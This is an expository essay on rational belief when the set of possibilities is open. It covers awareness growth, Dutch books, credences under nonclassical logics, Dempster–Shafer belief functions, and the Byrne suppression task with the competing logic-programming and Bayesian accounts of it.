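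### Do past surprises show how many lie ahead?

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the policy-maker might give the catch-all a negative value because major technologies have disrupted nature and society in unforeseen ways. She would need to decide which past technologies count as similar. Early industrialists did not foresee climate change, while most people in the late 1960s, when scientists first linked computers the size of small houses, did not foresee pocket computers.

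The number of surprises still to come is just as hard to estimate. In the Chinese restaurant process, new categories become rarer as observations accumulate, but this follows from the rule the modeller chose. Karni and Vierø allow for other patterns. If the patient learns of a third possible result, the nine states become 16. The four original states that involved only success and failure keep their relative probabilities, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but the probability of "none of the above" may fall, stay the same or rise. Explorers who found a new region of the earth had fewer left to find, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA settled some questions and raised many more. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to decisions with long time horizons. Neither version recommends one reaction over another, so the history of discoveries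 can support quite different estimates.

### Expecting to change one's mind

A person who can't say what she will discover may still have expectations about how it will affect her. Suppose the policy-maker predicts that once she has thought of more side effects, she will be less confident that the scheme is safe. It seems that she should be less confident now, since her later self will differ only in having thought of more. Under the principle that Steele and Stefánsson call *Awareness Reflection*, if the only change between now and some later time is that she becomes more aware, her credence in a claim now should equal the average of the credences she might have then, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is.

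They defend the principle with a Dutch book. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that her credence in "the scheme is safe" will become 0.4, but her current credence in the claim, conditional on that happening, is 0.6. A bookmaker can then sell her three bets at prices she considers fair that together guarantee her a loss.

| She pays now | She receives |
|---|---|
| $30 | $100 if her credence becomes 0.4 and the scheme is safe |
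| $30 | $60 if her credence doesn't become 0.4 |
| $10 | $20 if her credence becomes 0.4 |

If her credence doesn't become 0.4, she has paid $70 and gets $60 back. If it does, she receives $20, and the bookmaker then offers her $40 for a ticket that pays him $100 if the scheme is safe. She accepts, because that is the fair price at her new credence. Whatever she owes on this ticket equals what she wins on the first bet, so she again gets back $60 for her $70.

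The bets require her to have credences about her later credences, though not about which new possibilities she will think of. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the bookmaker has no bets to offer someone who lacks credences about her later credences. She must also be sure that nothing else, such as a mind-altering drug, will affect her judgement. Steele and Stefánsson propose a similar principle for preferences, and set aside cases in which awareness growth transforms a person's values. One of their examples of a possibly transformative experiment is planetary-scale geoengineering, so the principle may not cover the decision that motivates much of their discussion.

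Awareness Reflection is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. Someone deciding whether to go to the beach gives probability 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather she can't think of. She may expect that once she has thought of it, she will give sun and cloud either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Her expected future probabilities for sun and cloud are still 0.4 each, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, but she is certain that the ratio between them will change, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

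The principle does not allow the policy-maker to judge the scheme worthwhile today and still reject it because she expects to think worse of it later. Her present credences and values, including those for the catch-all, must reflect that worry. The principle does not determine how large the worry should be.

### Is unawareness only unfinished thinking?

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who try to do good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their verdict on an action, and that they probably have more to discover. He concludes that they should often suspend judgement. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, replies that they often missed these considerations because they lacked time to think. Suppose you know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie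 they provide. If a friend points out that a campaign against beef may therefore increase the number of days animals spend on factory farms, you may change your mind about the campaign without learning any new fact. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn that conclusion.

On this view, a person can estimate how much her unfinished thinking matters. Let v be her present estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let R be the expected square of the distance that further thought will move it. If she can't predict in which direction it will move, which is close to what Awareness Reflection demands, then

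P(further thought reverses the verdict) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v²/R)

If v is 3 and R is 1, the probability is at most one in ten. If v and R are both 1, it is at most one half. West suggests estimating R from how far earlier considerations moved the estimate, assuming that people tend to think of the most important ones first. An unexpectedly large change raises R, which is a reason to keep thinking. The chess program Stockfish uses a similar rule, searching for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing.

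A commenter objected that chess programs can rely on such rules because designers develop them on huge numbers of games, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West answered that the inequality holds for every probability distribution, but agreed that the estimate of R depends on that resemblance. This is a serious limitation, because someone about to meet a consideration unlike any they have met before will probably set R too low. West also accepts that the bound may not be small, and that a person's best guess may be poor even when further thought wouldn't change it.

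His account fits the householder, who only had to remember raccoons, and perhaps the inspector, who knew that test strips can be faulty. It doesn't fit Dekel and colleagues' example of a doctor 50 years earlier who was unaware of the possibility of AIDS. She couldn't have worked it out by thinking longer, because she lacked the necessary observations. West classes missing observations as ordinary uncertainty about the world and would leave them to Bayesian methods, but the doctor had no hypothesis about AIDS to apply those methods to.

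## Does a nonclassical logic remove the need for a closed set?

Probability theory relies on *classical logic*, the standard logic in which every claim is either true or false. In the axioms for sentences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, every truth of classical logic has a probability of 1, and if A and B are incompatible, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. "It was the cat or it was not the cat" is true whatever happened, so the householder must give it a credence of 1, and their credences in "the cat" and "not the cat" must sum to 1.

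Basing probability on a nonclassical logic could help someone with an open set of alternatives in two ways. It could let her withhold some belief from a hypothesis without giving it to the negation, or let her allow for a possibility she can't yet express. Several theories do the first, but the second is much harder.

### Credence as expected truth value

*Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams, 2013) starts with a colour patch on the border between red and orange. Many people think there is no fact about whether such a patch is red. If they are right, "the patch is red or it is not red" may not be true, and a theory of rational belief should not require certainty in it.

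Williams gives a recipe that works for any logic whose truth values are numbers from 0 to 1. First, list the ways things might be and give each a credence, so that the credences sum to 1. Then use the logic to find the truth value of a sentence in each case. Finally, multiply each truth value by the credence in that case and add up the results. In symbols, c(w) is the credence in case w and v(S, w) is the truth value of the sentence S in that case:

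P(S) = sum over all cases w of c(w) × v(S, w)

A credence is therefore an expected truth value. In classical logic the only truth values are 1 and 0, and the recipe gives ordinary probabilities. Other logics add a third status for borderline claims. Williams assigns this status a number by asking how confident someone who knew everything would be in a borderline claim. The answer might be 0 if such claims are neither true nor false, ½ if they are half true, or 1 if they are both true and false.

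Suppose that someone gives 0.3 to the patch being clearly red, 0.2 to its being clearly not red, and 0.5 to its being borderline.

| Value of a borderline claim | Credence in "red" | Credence in "not red" | Sum of the two | Credence in "red or not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

In the first row, she withholds half her credence from both "red" and "not red", but her credences in the three cases still sum to 1. The logic changes how much each case adds to her credence in a sentence, but she still has to assume that the list of cases is complete. If the patch turns out to be iridescent, red from one side and green from the other, she has no case for it. The recipe also applies only to sentences in a given language. Fagin and Halpern's lists of the sentences a person is aware of can mark what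 her vocabulary lacks, but they don't include credences.

Betting arguments can't settle which row is right. Williams reports a proof by Jeff Paris that credences are safe from a Dutch book exactly when they are expected truth values. The proof assumes that a bet on a borderline claim pays out in proportion to the claim's truth value, so one has to choose the logic before making the argument. Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, found the same dependence in supervaluationism, where "red" and "not red" can both fail to be true of a borderline patch, but "red or not red" is still true because it holds wherever one draws the line. If the bookmaker calls off bets on borderline claims, the fair price of a $100 ticket on "red" is $60, since 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If he pays half the prize on borderline claims, the fair price is $55, and if he pays only when the patch is clearly red,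 it is $30.

Updating also becomes stranger. Williams generalises conditionalisation by multiplying the credence in each case by the truth value of the evidence there and then rescaling. Suppose that borderline claims are half true and that someone is certain the patch is borderline, so her credence in "red" is 0.5. If she updates on "red", she multiplies her credence in the borderline case by ½ and rescales it to 1, which leaves her credence in "red" at 0.5. In classical probability, the probability of a claim given itself is always 1. The oddity doesn't arise if borderline claims have a value of 0 or 1.

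### Bets that nobody may ever settle

In intuitionistic logic, a person can assert a claim only once she has established it. She can assert "not A" once she has established that A will never turn out to be true. Until she has either established A or ruled it out, she cannot assert "A or not A", which is not a logical truth in this logic.

*From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson, 2003) builds a theory of credence on intuitionistic logic for people who think that someone with no evidence should have little confidence in either a claim or its negation. Other theorists with this aim had given up the rule that the probabilities of incompatible claims add. Weatherson keeps that rule and drops the requirement that "A or not A" has a probability of 1.

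One of those other theorists was the economist George Shackle, whose complaint resembled that of the critics of Bayesian models. Under probability theory, people should distribute certainty over a set of future events, but Shackle thought this set was undetermined because the future exists only in imagination. Weatherson suggests that Shackle should have stopped assigning certainty to "A or not A".

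Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, describe how to build such credences from a set of stages of knowledge, with weights that sum to 1. A claim's probability is the total weight of the stages at which it holds. "Not A" holds at a stage only if A holds neither there nor at any later stage a person might reach. Suppose the householder doesn't know at first what made the noise, and may later find that it was the cat or that it was the wind.

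| Stage at which her inquiry ends | Weight | Does "the cat" hold? | Does "not the cat" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never finds out | 0.5 | No | No |
| She finds that it was the cat | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| She finds that it was the wind | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Probability of the claim | | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At the first stage "not the cat" doesn't hold, because she might still find that it was the cat. Her credences in "the cat" and "not the cat" add up to 0.5, which is also her credence in "the cat or not the cat".

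A classical bookmaker will offer to buy a $100 ticket on "the cat" from her for $30 and one on "not the cat" for $20. He reasons that one of the tickets must win, so she will lose $50. Weatherson replies, following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, that a ticket wins only if somebody finds out the answer. If nobody does, she keeps the $50. Harman adds that the bookmaker's argument assumes "the cat or not the cat", which is the point in dispute. Weatherson proves that if bets work this way, and an "A or B" ticket wins only when a ticket on A or a ticket on B would, a person's credences are coherent exactly when they follow the intuitionistic rules. Weatherson admits that his assumption that a set of bets is worth the sum of its parts is unrealistic.

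So the theory does let the householder withhold belief, but the 0.5 she withholds covers the chance that she will never know, not the chance of an unlisted cause. "Neither the cat nor the wind" doesn't hold at any stage in the table, so its probability is 0. Its negation holds at every stage, so she is certain that the claim is false and rules out the raccoon, just as she did under classical logic. She could add a stage at which she finds that it was neither, but a classical reasoner can add the same catch-all. A classical reasoner could also copy the rest of the table by treating the three stages as mutually exclusive outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

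Intuitionistic logic can affect a person's credences even if she isn't convinced by it. Suppose the householder is 90% confident in classical logic and 10% confident in intuitionistic logic. Under classical logic she would give 0.6 to the cat and 0.4 to "not the cat", and under intuitionistic logic she would give the credences in the table. Weighting these by her confidence in each logic gives 0.57 and 0.38, which add up to 0.95. Jehle and Weatherson prove that, under certain conditions, a mixture like this always follows the intuitionistic rules. They think nobody should have to be certain of classical logic.

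### Credences without a complete domain

Bruno de Finetti kept classical logic for plain claims but gave conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then C", three possible values. If it was the cat, "If it was the cat, the noise will stop when the light comes on" is true if the noise stops and false if it goes on. If it was not the cat, the sentence is void, like a cancelled bet.

*The new psychology of reasoning* (Pfeifer, 2013) takes a person's credence in "If A, then C" to be the probability of C given A. Textbooks define this as P(A and C) divided by P(A). In de Finetti's *coherence approach*, a person can assign this probability directly, without having a credence in A or in "A and C". *Mental probability logic* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2009) recommends the approach to psychologists partly because it doesn't require a set of events closed under negation and conjunction. A person can assign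 probabilities to the few events she has a view about, and not to every combination of them, as long as no set of bets priced at her credences guarantees her a loss.

Suppose the householder gives the cat a probability of 0.6, thinks the noise would stop with probability 0.5 if the cat caused it, and has no opinion about other causes. The probability that the noise stops is then at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which assumes the noise would be certain to stop if anything else caused it. The food inspector could likewise leave out the number she lacked, but if she reserves 1% for unlisted explanations, the probability of a dirty kitchen could still be anywhere from 1.6% to nearly 100%.

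The approach handles new possibilities well in one respect, because nobody has to fix the domain in advance. If the householder has a credence only in the cat, she can coherently give the raccoon any credence from 0 to 0.4 when she thinks of it. But if she has also given 0.4 to the wind, she has no credence left for the raccoon, as before.

Pfeifer points out that in this approach a hypothesis H can have a probability of 0 and still have a positive probability given some evidence E. This can happen only if E also had a probability of 0, because the probability of "H and E" equals P(H given E) × P(E) and cannot exceed that of H. The inspector had left no credence for contaminated strips but gave five positives a probability of 0.00016, so the probability of contaminated strips would stay at 0. This property helps only when a person had completely ruled out the evidence and has the hypothesis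 in mind.

Pfeifer tested how people reason with partial information by showing 20 Cambridge students pictures of dice with some sides covered. Every side was black or white and had a circle, a triangle or a square on it. One die had two white sides, one black side with a circle, one black side without, and two covered sides. The students were asked how sure they could be that "if the side facing up shows black, then the side shows a circle". For de Finetti's conditional, the answer is between 1 in 4 and 3 in 4. Over 17 dice, 65.6% of the answers fitted de Finetti's conditional. Only 5.6% fitted "black and a circle", and 0.3% fitted the conditional of classical logic, which is true whenever the side is not black. The share fitting de Finetti's conditional rose from 38.3% in the first three tasks to 83.3% in the last three.

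The study was small, but it shows that people can reason sensibly with ranges. It doesn't test an open set of alternatives, because the students knew every colour and shape that a covered side might have. Some students ignored the covered sides when working out the lower limit, and answered "at least 1 out of 2" for dice like this one.

The coherence approach still requires credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1. A person who gives 0.6 to the cat must give 0.4 to "not the cat" if asked. Politzer and Bonnefon (2009), in *Let us not put the probabilistic cart before the uncertainty bull*, ask why psychologists assume this about people. They doubt that when a conjecture becomes more credible, its negation always becomes less credible by exactly the same amount. They want experiments to decide, and they mention the theory of belief functions as one alternative.

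### Belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the theory of *belief functions* in the 1960s and 1970s. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the householder can give portions of her credence, called *mass*, to single hypotheses or to sets of them, without dividing a set's portion among its members. Suppose she gives a mass of 0.5 to the cat because she heard something like paws, 0.2 to the wind because she heard something like a draught, and 0.3 to "the cat or the wind" because she heard a thump that either could have made.

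A reasoner's *belief* in a hypothesis is the total mass that supports it specifically. Its *plausibility* also includes the mass that might turn out to support it. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) adds a *betting probability*, which divides the mass on each set equally among its members.

| Hypothesis | Belief | Betting probability | Plausibility |
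|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Wind | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Cat or wind | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Her beliefs in the cat and the wind add up to 0.7, and she assigns the other 0.3 to neither. If she had no evidence, she could put all the mass on "the cat or the wind", and each would have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. A probability of one half for each would not distinguish her ignorance from knowledge that the two were equally common. Williams notes that belief functions are exactly the credences that his recipe gives for supervaluationist logic.

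But her belief in "the cat or the wind" is 1, so the set is still closed. In this form, the theory lets her be undecided between the listed hypotheses but doesn't let her give any belief to an unlisted one, such as a raccoon.

### Putting weight on "none of these"

From the late 1980s, Philippe Smets developed his version, the *transferable belief model*, which does not require the list of hypotheses to be complete. It allows mass to fall on the *empty set*, which contains no hypotheses.

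The difference appears when a neighbour tells the householder that the night was completely still, so the noise was not the wind. The 0.5 on the cat stays there, and the 0.3 on "the cat or the wind" moves to the cat. Shafer discards the 0.2 on the wind and rescales the remaining 0.8 to 1, which makes her certain that it was the cat. Smets moves the 0.2 to the empty set, so she believes in the cat to degree 0.8. Smets (2013) explains in *About Updating* that "not the wind" means the same as "the cat" only if the list is closed.

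Smets thought that there was "no single 'good' rule" for updating belief functions. He illustrated the choice of rule with 100 voters and five candidates, a to e. Each voter names a set of candidates but has not yet chosen among them. Then a and b die in a car accident. Voters who also named other candidates will choose among those, but 13 voters had named only a, or only a and b.

| What happens to the 13 voters | Possible share of the vote for candidate c |
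|---|---|
| They cast blank votes (Smets's open-world rule) | 15% to 65% |
| They stay at home, and only the other 87 count (Shafer's rule) | 17.2% to 74.7% |
| They have to choose c, d or e | 15% to 78% |

A Bayesian would have one rule, conditionalisation, but the user of belief functions first has to decide which of these stories fits her evidence. Her choice affects whether she assigns any belief to "none of these".

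Other theorists interpret mass on the empty set differently. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) treats it as a sign that earlier observations were inconsistent, and not as evidence about whether the truth lies outside the list. On this view, the householder was wrong to think she heard a draught, and she should discard that mistake and rescale. One of Smets's own examples supports this reading. If one witness says a claim is true and another says it is false, all the mass moves to the empty set. The claim and its negation leave no third possibility, so a witness must be mistaken.

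Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, also describes this mass as the amount of conflict in a person's evidence. When she lists the hypotheses she can think of, he says, the mass corresponds to the belief she would have given to the possibilities she missed. But he accepts that she "surely cannot express" beliefs about those possibilities. She can infer from the 0.2 that something is wrong with her evidence or her list, but not which.

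Skau and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by allowing no mass on the empty set. They let a person put mass directly on negations, such as "anything except rain". In their example, two weather forecasters, Alice and Bob, know about rain, snow and hail. Alice gives 0.9 to "neither hail nor snow" and 0.1 to "not hail". Bob gives 0.9 to "neither rain nor snow" and 0.1 to "not rain". To combine the forecasts, they multiply each of Alice's masses by each of Bob's and assign the product to the conjunction of the two claims. Three of the four products rule out rain, snow and hail, and they sum to 0.81 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.99. The weather is therefore almost certainly something other than the three types the forecasters know about.

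This improves on a closed list because the evidence itself can raise "none of these" to near certainty, whereas the probability of a catch-all with an unspecified prior remains unknown. But Alice and Bob have to be willing to rule things out this confidently, and their conclusion doesn't identify the actual weather. If somebody then suggests sleet, sleet has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

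Belief functions also face a betting objection. If the householder used her beliefs of 0.5 and 0.2 as prices, a bookmaker could buy $100 tickets on the cat and the wind from her for $70 and collect $100. The transferable belief model avoids this by separating belief from betting. When a person has to bet, she converts her masses into betting probabilities, which sum to 1. Skau and colleagues treat a belief as the lower limit of an unknown probability, but Smets (2013) rejects that interpretation in *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model*.

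To make the conversion, she has to decide which hypotheses are on the list. Suppose she puts the 0.3 on "anything at all" instead of "the cat or the wind". If she lists only the cat and the wind, the fair price of a $100 ticket is $65 on the cat and $35 on the wind. If she adds the raccoon, she divides the 0.3 three ways, and the prices fall to $60 and $30, although she has learned nothing new about the cat or the wind. The ratio between the two prices also changes, which reverse Bayesianism forbids. Skau and colleagues accept that betting probabilities may be unstable when the list is probably incomplete.

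## Do people reason by treating unmentioned exceptions as absent?

The householder assumed that she had no house guest until she found the note about her brother. Her reasoning was *nonmonotonic*, meaning that a new premise could overturn an earlier conclusion. In classical logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows from those premises plus any others.

Some researchers think this kind of closed-world reasoning describes ordinary thinking better than probability does. Much of their dispute with Bayesian psychologists concerns an experiment in which participants judge whether a woman will go to the library.

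### The suppression task

Byrne (1989), in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, divided college students into three groups. All of them read "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library". The second group also read that she will study late there if she has some textbooks to read, and the third that she will do so if the library stays open. The students then learned a further fact, for example that she has an essay to write, and decided what followed. The table shows how many drew each conclusion, as reported in Sakama's *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023).

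| Inference | Essay rule alone | With the textbook rule | With the opening-hours rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay, so she will be in the library (*modus ponens*) | 96% | 96% | 38% |
| She won't be in the library, so she has no essay (*modus tollens*) | 92% | 96% | 33% |
| She will be in the library, so she has an essay (*affirming the consequent*) | 71% | 13% | 54% |
| She has no essay, so she won't be in the library (*denying the antecedent*) | 46% | 4% | 63% |

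In classical logic, modus ponens and modus tollens are valid and the other two inferences are fallacies, because she might go to the library for some other reason. The textbook rule reminded students of such a reason, and most of them did not commit the fallacies. More surprisingly, only 38% of the third group, who were given the opening-hours rule, drew the conclusion, even though they had all the premises from which it followed for the first group.

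Psychologists call this drop *suppression*. The word describes a difference between groups, since each student saw only one version and nobody took a conclusion back. Byrne's acceptance rate is on the low side. In a later experiment by Kristien Dieussaert and colleagues, the opening-hours rule lowered acceptance of modus ponens from 90% to 60%. Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, reviewed studies that asked people directly what follows, and found that typically about half still accept the inference. The effect is not limited to students. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, tested 120 undergraduates and 120 policemen, and argued that suppression depends on how salient the added condition is.

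The two added rules have the same grammatical form but opposite effects, so Byrne concluded that people do not reason by applying built-in rules to the form of sentences. She thought they imagine the situations that the premises describe. In those situations, textbooks are another possible reason for the woman to be in the library, while the library must also be open for her to study there.

### If nothing abnormal is the case

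The cognitive scientist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen think instead that people do use logic, but first have to work out what the premises mean. A notice on the London Underground told passengers to press the alarm button in an emergency, and added that the driver will stop if any part of the train is in a station. Read literally, this means that a train in a station could never leave. Passengers combine the two separate statements and understand that the driver will stop if someone has pressed the button and part of the train is in a station. Students who hear about opening hours may combine conditions in the same way.

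Stenning and van Lambalgen published their account in *Semantic interpretation as computation in nonmonotonic logic* (2005), and developed it in a 2008 book, *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*. They begin with the exceptions that everyday rules leave out. A glass dropped on a hard floor will break, unless someone catches it, and nobody thinks the rule false on that account. They therefore read "if p, then q" as

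if p, and nothing abnormal is the case, then q

The phrase "nothing abnormal" covers every exception, including those the speaker could not name. If nothing in the premises or her background knowledge points to an abnormality, the student assumes there is none, just as travellers assume there is no train between 5.00 and 5.10 if the timetable lists none.

The calculation comes from *logic programming*, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Statements can be true, false or undecided, and all start as undecided. In each round, a statement becomes true if the conditions of some rule for it are true, and false if there are rules for it and the conditions of all of them have failed. The calculation stops when a round changes nothing. The result is the *minimal model*, in which any statement the program does not determine stays undecided.

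The essay rule gives a program with three lines. She has an essay. If she has an essay and nothing abnormal is the case, she will be in the library. There is no known abnormality. When the student hears the opening-hours rule, her general knowledge supplies another line, that a closed library is an abnormality for the essay rule. (Likewise, having no reason to go is an abnormality for the opening-hours rule.)

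| Statement | Start | Essay rule alone, round 1 | Essay rule alone, round 2 | Both rules, round 1 | Both rules, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has an essay | Undecided | True | True | True | True |
| Something abnormal affects the essay rule | Undecided | False | False | Undecided | Undecided |
| The library is open | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| She will be in the library | Undecided | Undecided | True | Undecided | Undecided |

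With both rules, the student no longer knows whether there is an abnormality, because that now depends on whether the library is open. She therefore withdraws her conclusion without judging it false. This requires her to apply the closed-world assumption selectively. Stenning and van Lambalgen always apply it to abnormalities, but not necessarily to other statements. If the student also assumed that the library was closed because nobody had said it was open, she would conclude that the woman will not be there.

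The same method explains the fallacies. If an essay is the only listed reason for going to the library, a student who treats the list as complete will conclude that a woman without an essay stays away. This no longer follows when the textbook rule adds a second reason, but it still follows with the opening-hours rule, which adds a condition and no new reason. For the two inferences that run backwards from the library to the essay, the student assumes that one of the listed rules explains what happened. If the woman is in the library, the student concludes that she has an essay or, with the textbook rule, an essay or some textbooks. If she isn't there and the library may be closed, the closure could be the reason, so the student can't say whether she has an essay.

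This method gives a yes or a no for each of the 12 cells in Byrne's table. In every row, the cells with a "no" have the lowest percentages, as they do in Dieussaert's data. The method is less informative about the size of the percentages, since over half of Byrne's first group rejected denying the antecedent, which it allows. Stenning and van Lambalgen answer that such students do not treat the list of reasons as complete. In interviews, they also found people who rejected modus ponens because they could think of an exception. Both explanations are plausible, but a method with so many variants can fit almost any single answer. Stenning and van Lambalgen agree that group percentages cannot show how any one person reasons, and want researchers to follow individuals through the whole series of inferences.

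"Something abnormal" resembles a catch-all hypothesis, because both stand for possibilities nobody has named. The catch-all needs a prior and a likelihood, which the food inspector could not supply, whereas an abnormality only needs to be set to "false" until the student hears of an exception. This means she cannot represent how likely an exception is. In the minimal model, the woman will be in the library, with no allowance for the one evening in 50 when she has flu.

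### Exceptions as probabilities

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater also think that everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic. In a 2009 summary of their book *Bayesian Rationality*, they give the example of someone who expects a can after putting 50p in a drinks machine. The rule that 50p gets you a can has exceptions, since the power may be off, the machine may be empty or the coin may stick. If one exception made the rule false, almost every rule outside mathematics would be false and people could not reason from any of them.

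Their solution is that the probability of "if p, then q" is the probability of q given p, as in the approach that Pfeifer tested with dice. To find it, a person uses the *Ramsey test*: she supposes that p is true, adjusts her other beliefs to fit, and judges how confident she is in q. If she gives 0.9 to "if it is sunny in Wimbledon, John plays tennis" and learns that it is sunny, conditionalisation gives her a credence of 0.9 that John is playing. The other 0.1 covers the exceptions, which she does not have to list.

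The remaining three inferences also need credences in p and in q. Suppose a student thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the woman has an essay, and that she goes to the library with probability 0.9 if she has one and 0.3 if she hasn't. The textbook rule raises the 0.3 to 0.7. The opening-hours rule instead leads the student to give the library only a 0.6 probability of being open, which multiplies both original figures by 0.6.

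| Inference | Essay rule alone | With the textbook rule | With the opening-hours rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Modus tollens | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Affirming the consequent | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Denying the antecedent | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

The example reproduces most of the pattern with three numbers and one adjustment for each added rule. Both valid inferences become weaker when the library may be closed, and both fallacies become weaker when she may have textbooks. With the essay rule alone, the four inferences also come out in the order people usually rank them. The example fails in one place, because the textbook rule lowers modus tollens, whereas acceptance rose slightly in Byrne's experiment and stayed at 69% in Dieussaert's. This discrepancy nearly disappears if exceptions to the essay rule are very rare. With 0.99 in place of 0.9, modus tollens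 falls only from 0.99 to 0.97.

Oaksford and Chater fitted their model to pooled results from many experiments, but at first it predicted too small a gap between modus ponens and modus tollens. They explained the larger gap by noting that "the car did not start" would be an odd thing to say unless someone had turned the key. The listener therefore suspects an exception to "if I turn the key, the car starts" and trusts the rule less. With this change the model fitted much better. The observation about conversation is sensible, but they added it after the simpler model had failed. They also compare a probability for one reasoner with the percentage of people who accept a conclusion, a practice that Eberhardt and Danks criticised.

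### Does hearing of an exception change the probability?

Stenning and van Lambalgen (2009), in *"Nonmonotonic" does not mean "probabilistic"*, objected to the step in which the student lowers her probability on hearing about opening hours. Suppose that her probability for the library, given an essay, is 0.9. Once she thinks of opening hours, she can divide it into two cases. If the library's hours have nothing to do with her essays, then

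P(library | essay) = P(library | essay, open) × P(open) + P(library | essay, closed) × P(closed)

Nobody can study in a closed library, so the last term is zero. The left side is still 0.9, because the student has only written the same probability in more detail. If she thinks the library is open with probability 0.9, for example, then P(library | essay, open) must be 1. Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that the only rational way to enlarge a set of possibilities is to keep the old probabilities, so a drop to 0.54 has no Bayesian justification.

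A Bayesian could say instead that "the library is closed" was in the student's hypothesis space all along. But if its probability was zero, conditionalisation could never raise it. If its probability was tiny but positive, so was that of every other exception she wasn't thinking about, and she would have had to store them all and keep them consistent. Stenning and van Lambalgen conclude that a probabilistic model needs a separate theory of how people change their probabilities in ways that Bayes' rule does not cover, and they ask whether the probabilities are then still necessary.

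In Steele and Stefánsson's example of the film in an unknown language, thinking of a new distinction changes an old probability for good reason. This casts doubt on the claim that old probabilities must always stay the same. The example still supports the main point, because the change does not come from conditionalisation.

Oaksford and Chater accepted that a Bayesian analysis of the premises alone cannot explain suppression. They argued that being told something is different from merely learning that it is true, because the listener also learns that somebody thought it worth saying. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.05 to the library being closed. She thinks a speaker would mention opening hours with probability 0.8 if it might well be closed that night, and 0.1 otherwise. When someone mentions them, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a closed library to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095),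 or about 0.30. If the woman always goes when she has an essay and the library is open, ordinary conditionalisation on the speaker's remark produces suppression by lowering the probability that she will be there from 0.95 to 0.70.

This seems a good answer for libraries, because everyone knows that they close. But it requires the student to have given some credence to the library being closed before anybody mentioned it, so it doesn't explain how she handles an exception she had never heard of. It also doesn't explain how she stores the other exceptions that she knows about but isn't thinking of.

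Stenning and van Lambalgen were more conciliatory in *The logical response to a noisy world* (2010). They wrote that if people regard a rule as uncertain, conditionalisation may well be part of the right description of the problem people are solving. But they argued that a description at Marr's computational level should also include how people interpret the premises, which comes before any calculation.

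Oaksford and Chater doubt that a logic of exceptions can decide which of two conflicting rules of thumb gives way by looking only at the form of the rules. For example, John goes to the park if it is sunny, and it is sunny, but the police arrested him at dawn, and people under arrest don't go to the park. The form of these rules may not settle where John is, because arrests can be brief and some police stations may be in parks. A person has to judge how strong each argument is, and probability provides degrees of strength.

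### What the later evidence supports

In experiments that began in the 1990s, psychologists showed people only the basic rule. Denise Cummins found in 1995 that acceptance of modus ponens depended on how many *disabling conditions* a rule had, meaning circumstances in which p happens and q doesn't. In such studies, a separate group usually lists as many of these as it can think of in a minute. People therefore take account of unmentioned exceptions that come to mind easily, instead of treating them all as absent. Cariani and Rips point out, however, that the results of these experiments vary more than those of experiments with an explicit second rule.

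Stenning and van Lambalgen treated "disabling condition" as another name for an abnormality. But people also care how often exceptions occur, which is a problem for their account. Sonja Geiger and Klaus Oberauer reported in 2007 that when participants knew how frequent the exceptions were, the number of different exceptions had no effect. Philip Fernbach and Christopher Erb (2013) calculated a disabling probability for each condition by multiplying how often it occurs by how reliably it prevents the effect. If the library is closed one evening in five, and that always keeps the woman away, the disabling probability is 0.2. If she is ill one evening in ten, and illness keeps her at home half the time, it is 0.05. The chance that neither stops her is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is how strongly one should accept modus ponens if there are no other exceptions.

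Stenning and van Lambalgen suggested that a neural network running their logic could count how often each abnormality becomes active, and so produce something like frequencies. Oaksford and Chater (2016), in *Probabilities, causation, and logic programming in conditional reasoning*, called this an ad hoc addition that any theory could make. They seem right, because the logic needs extra machinery to accommodate frequencies, while the probabilistic account predicts that frequencies matter.

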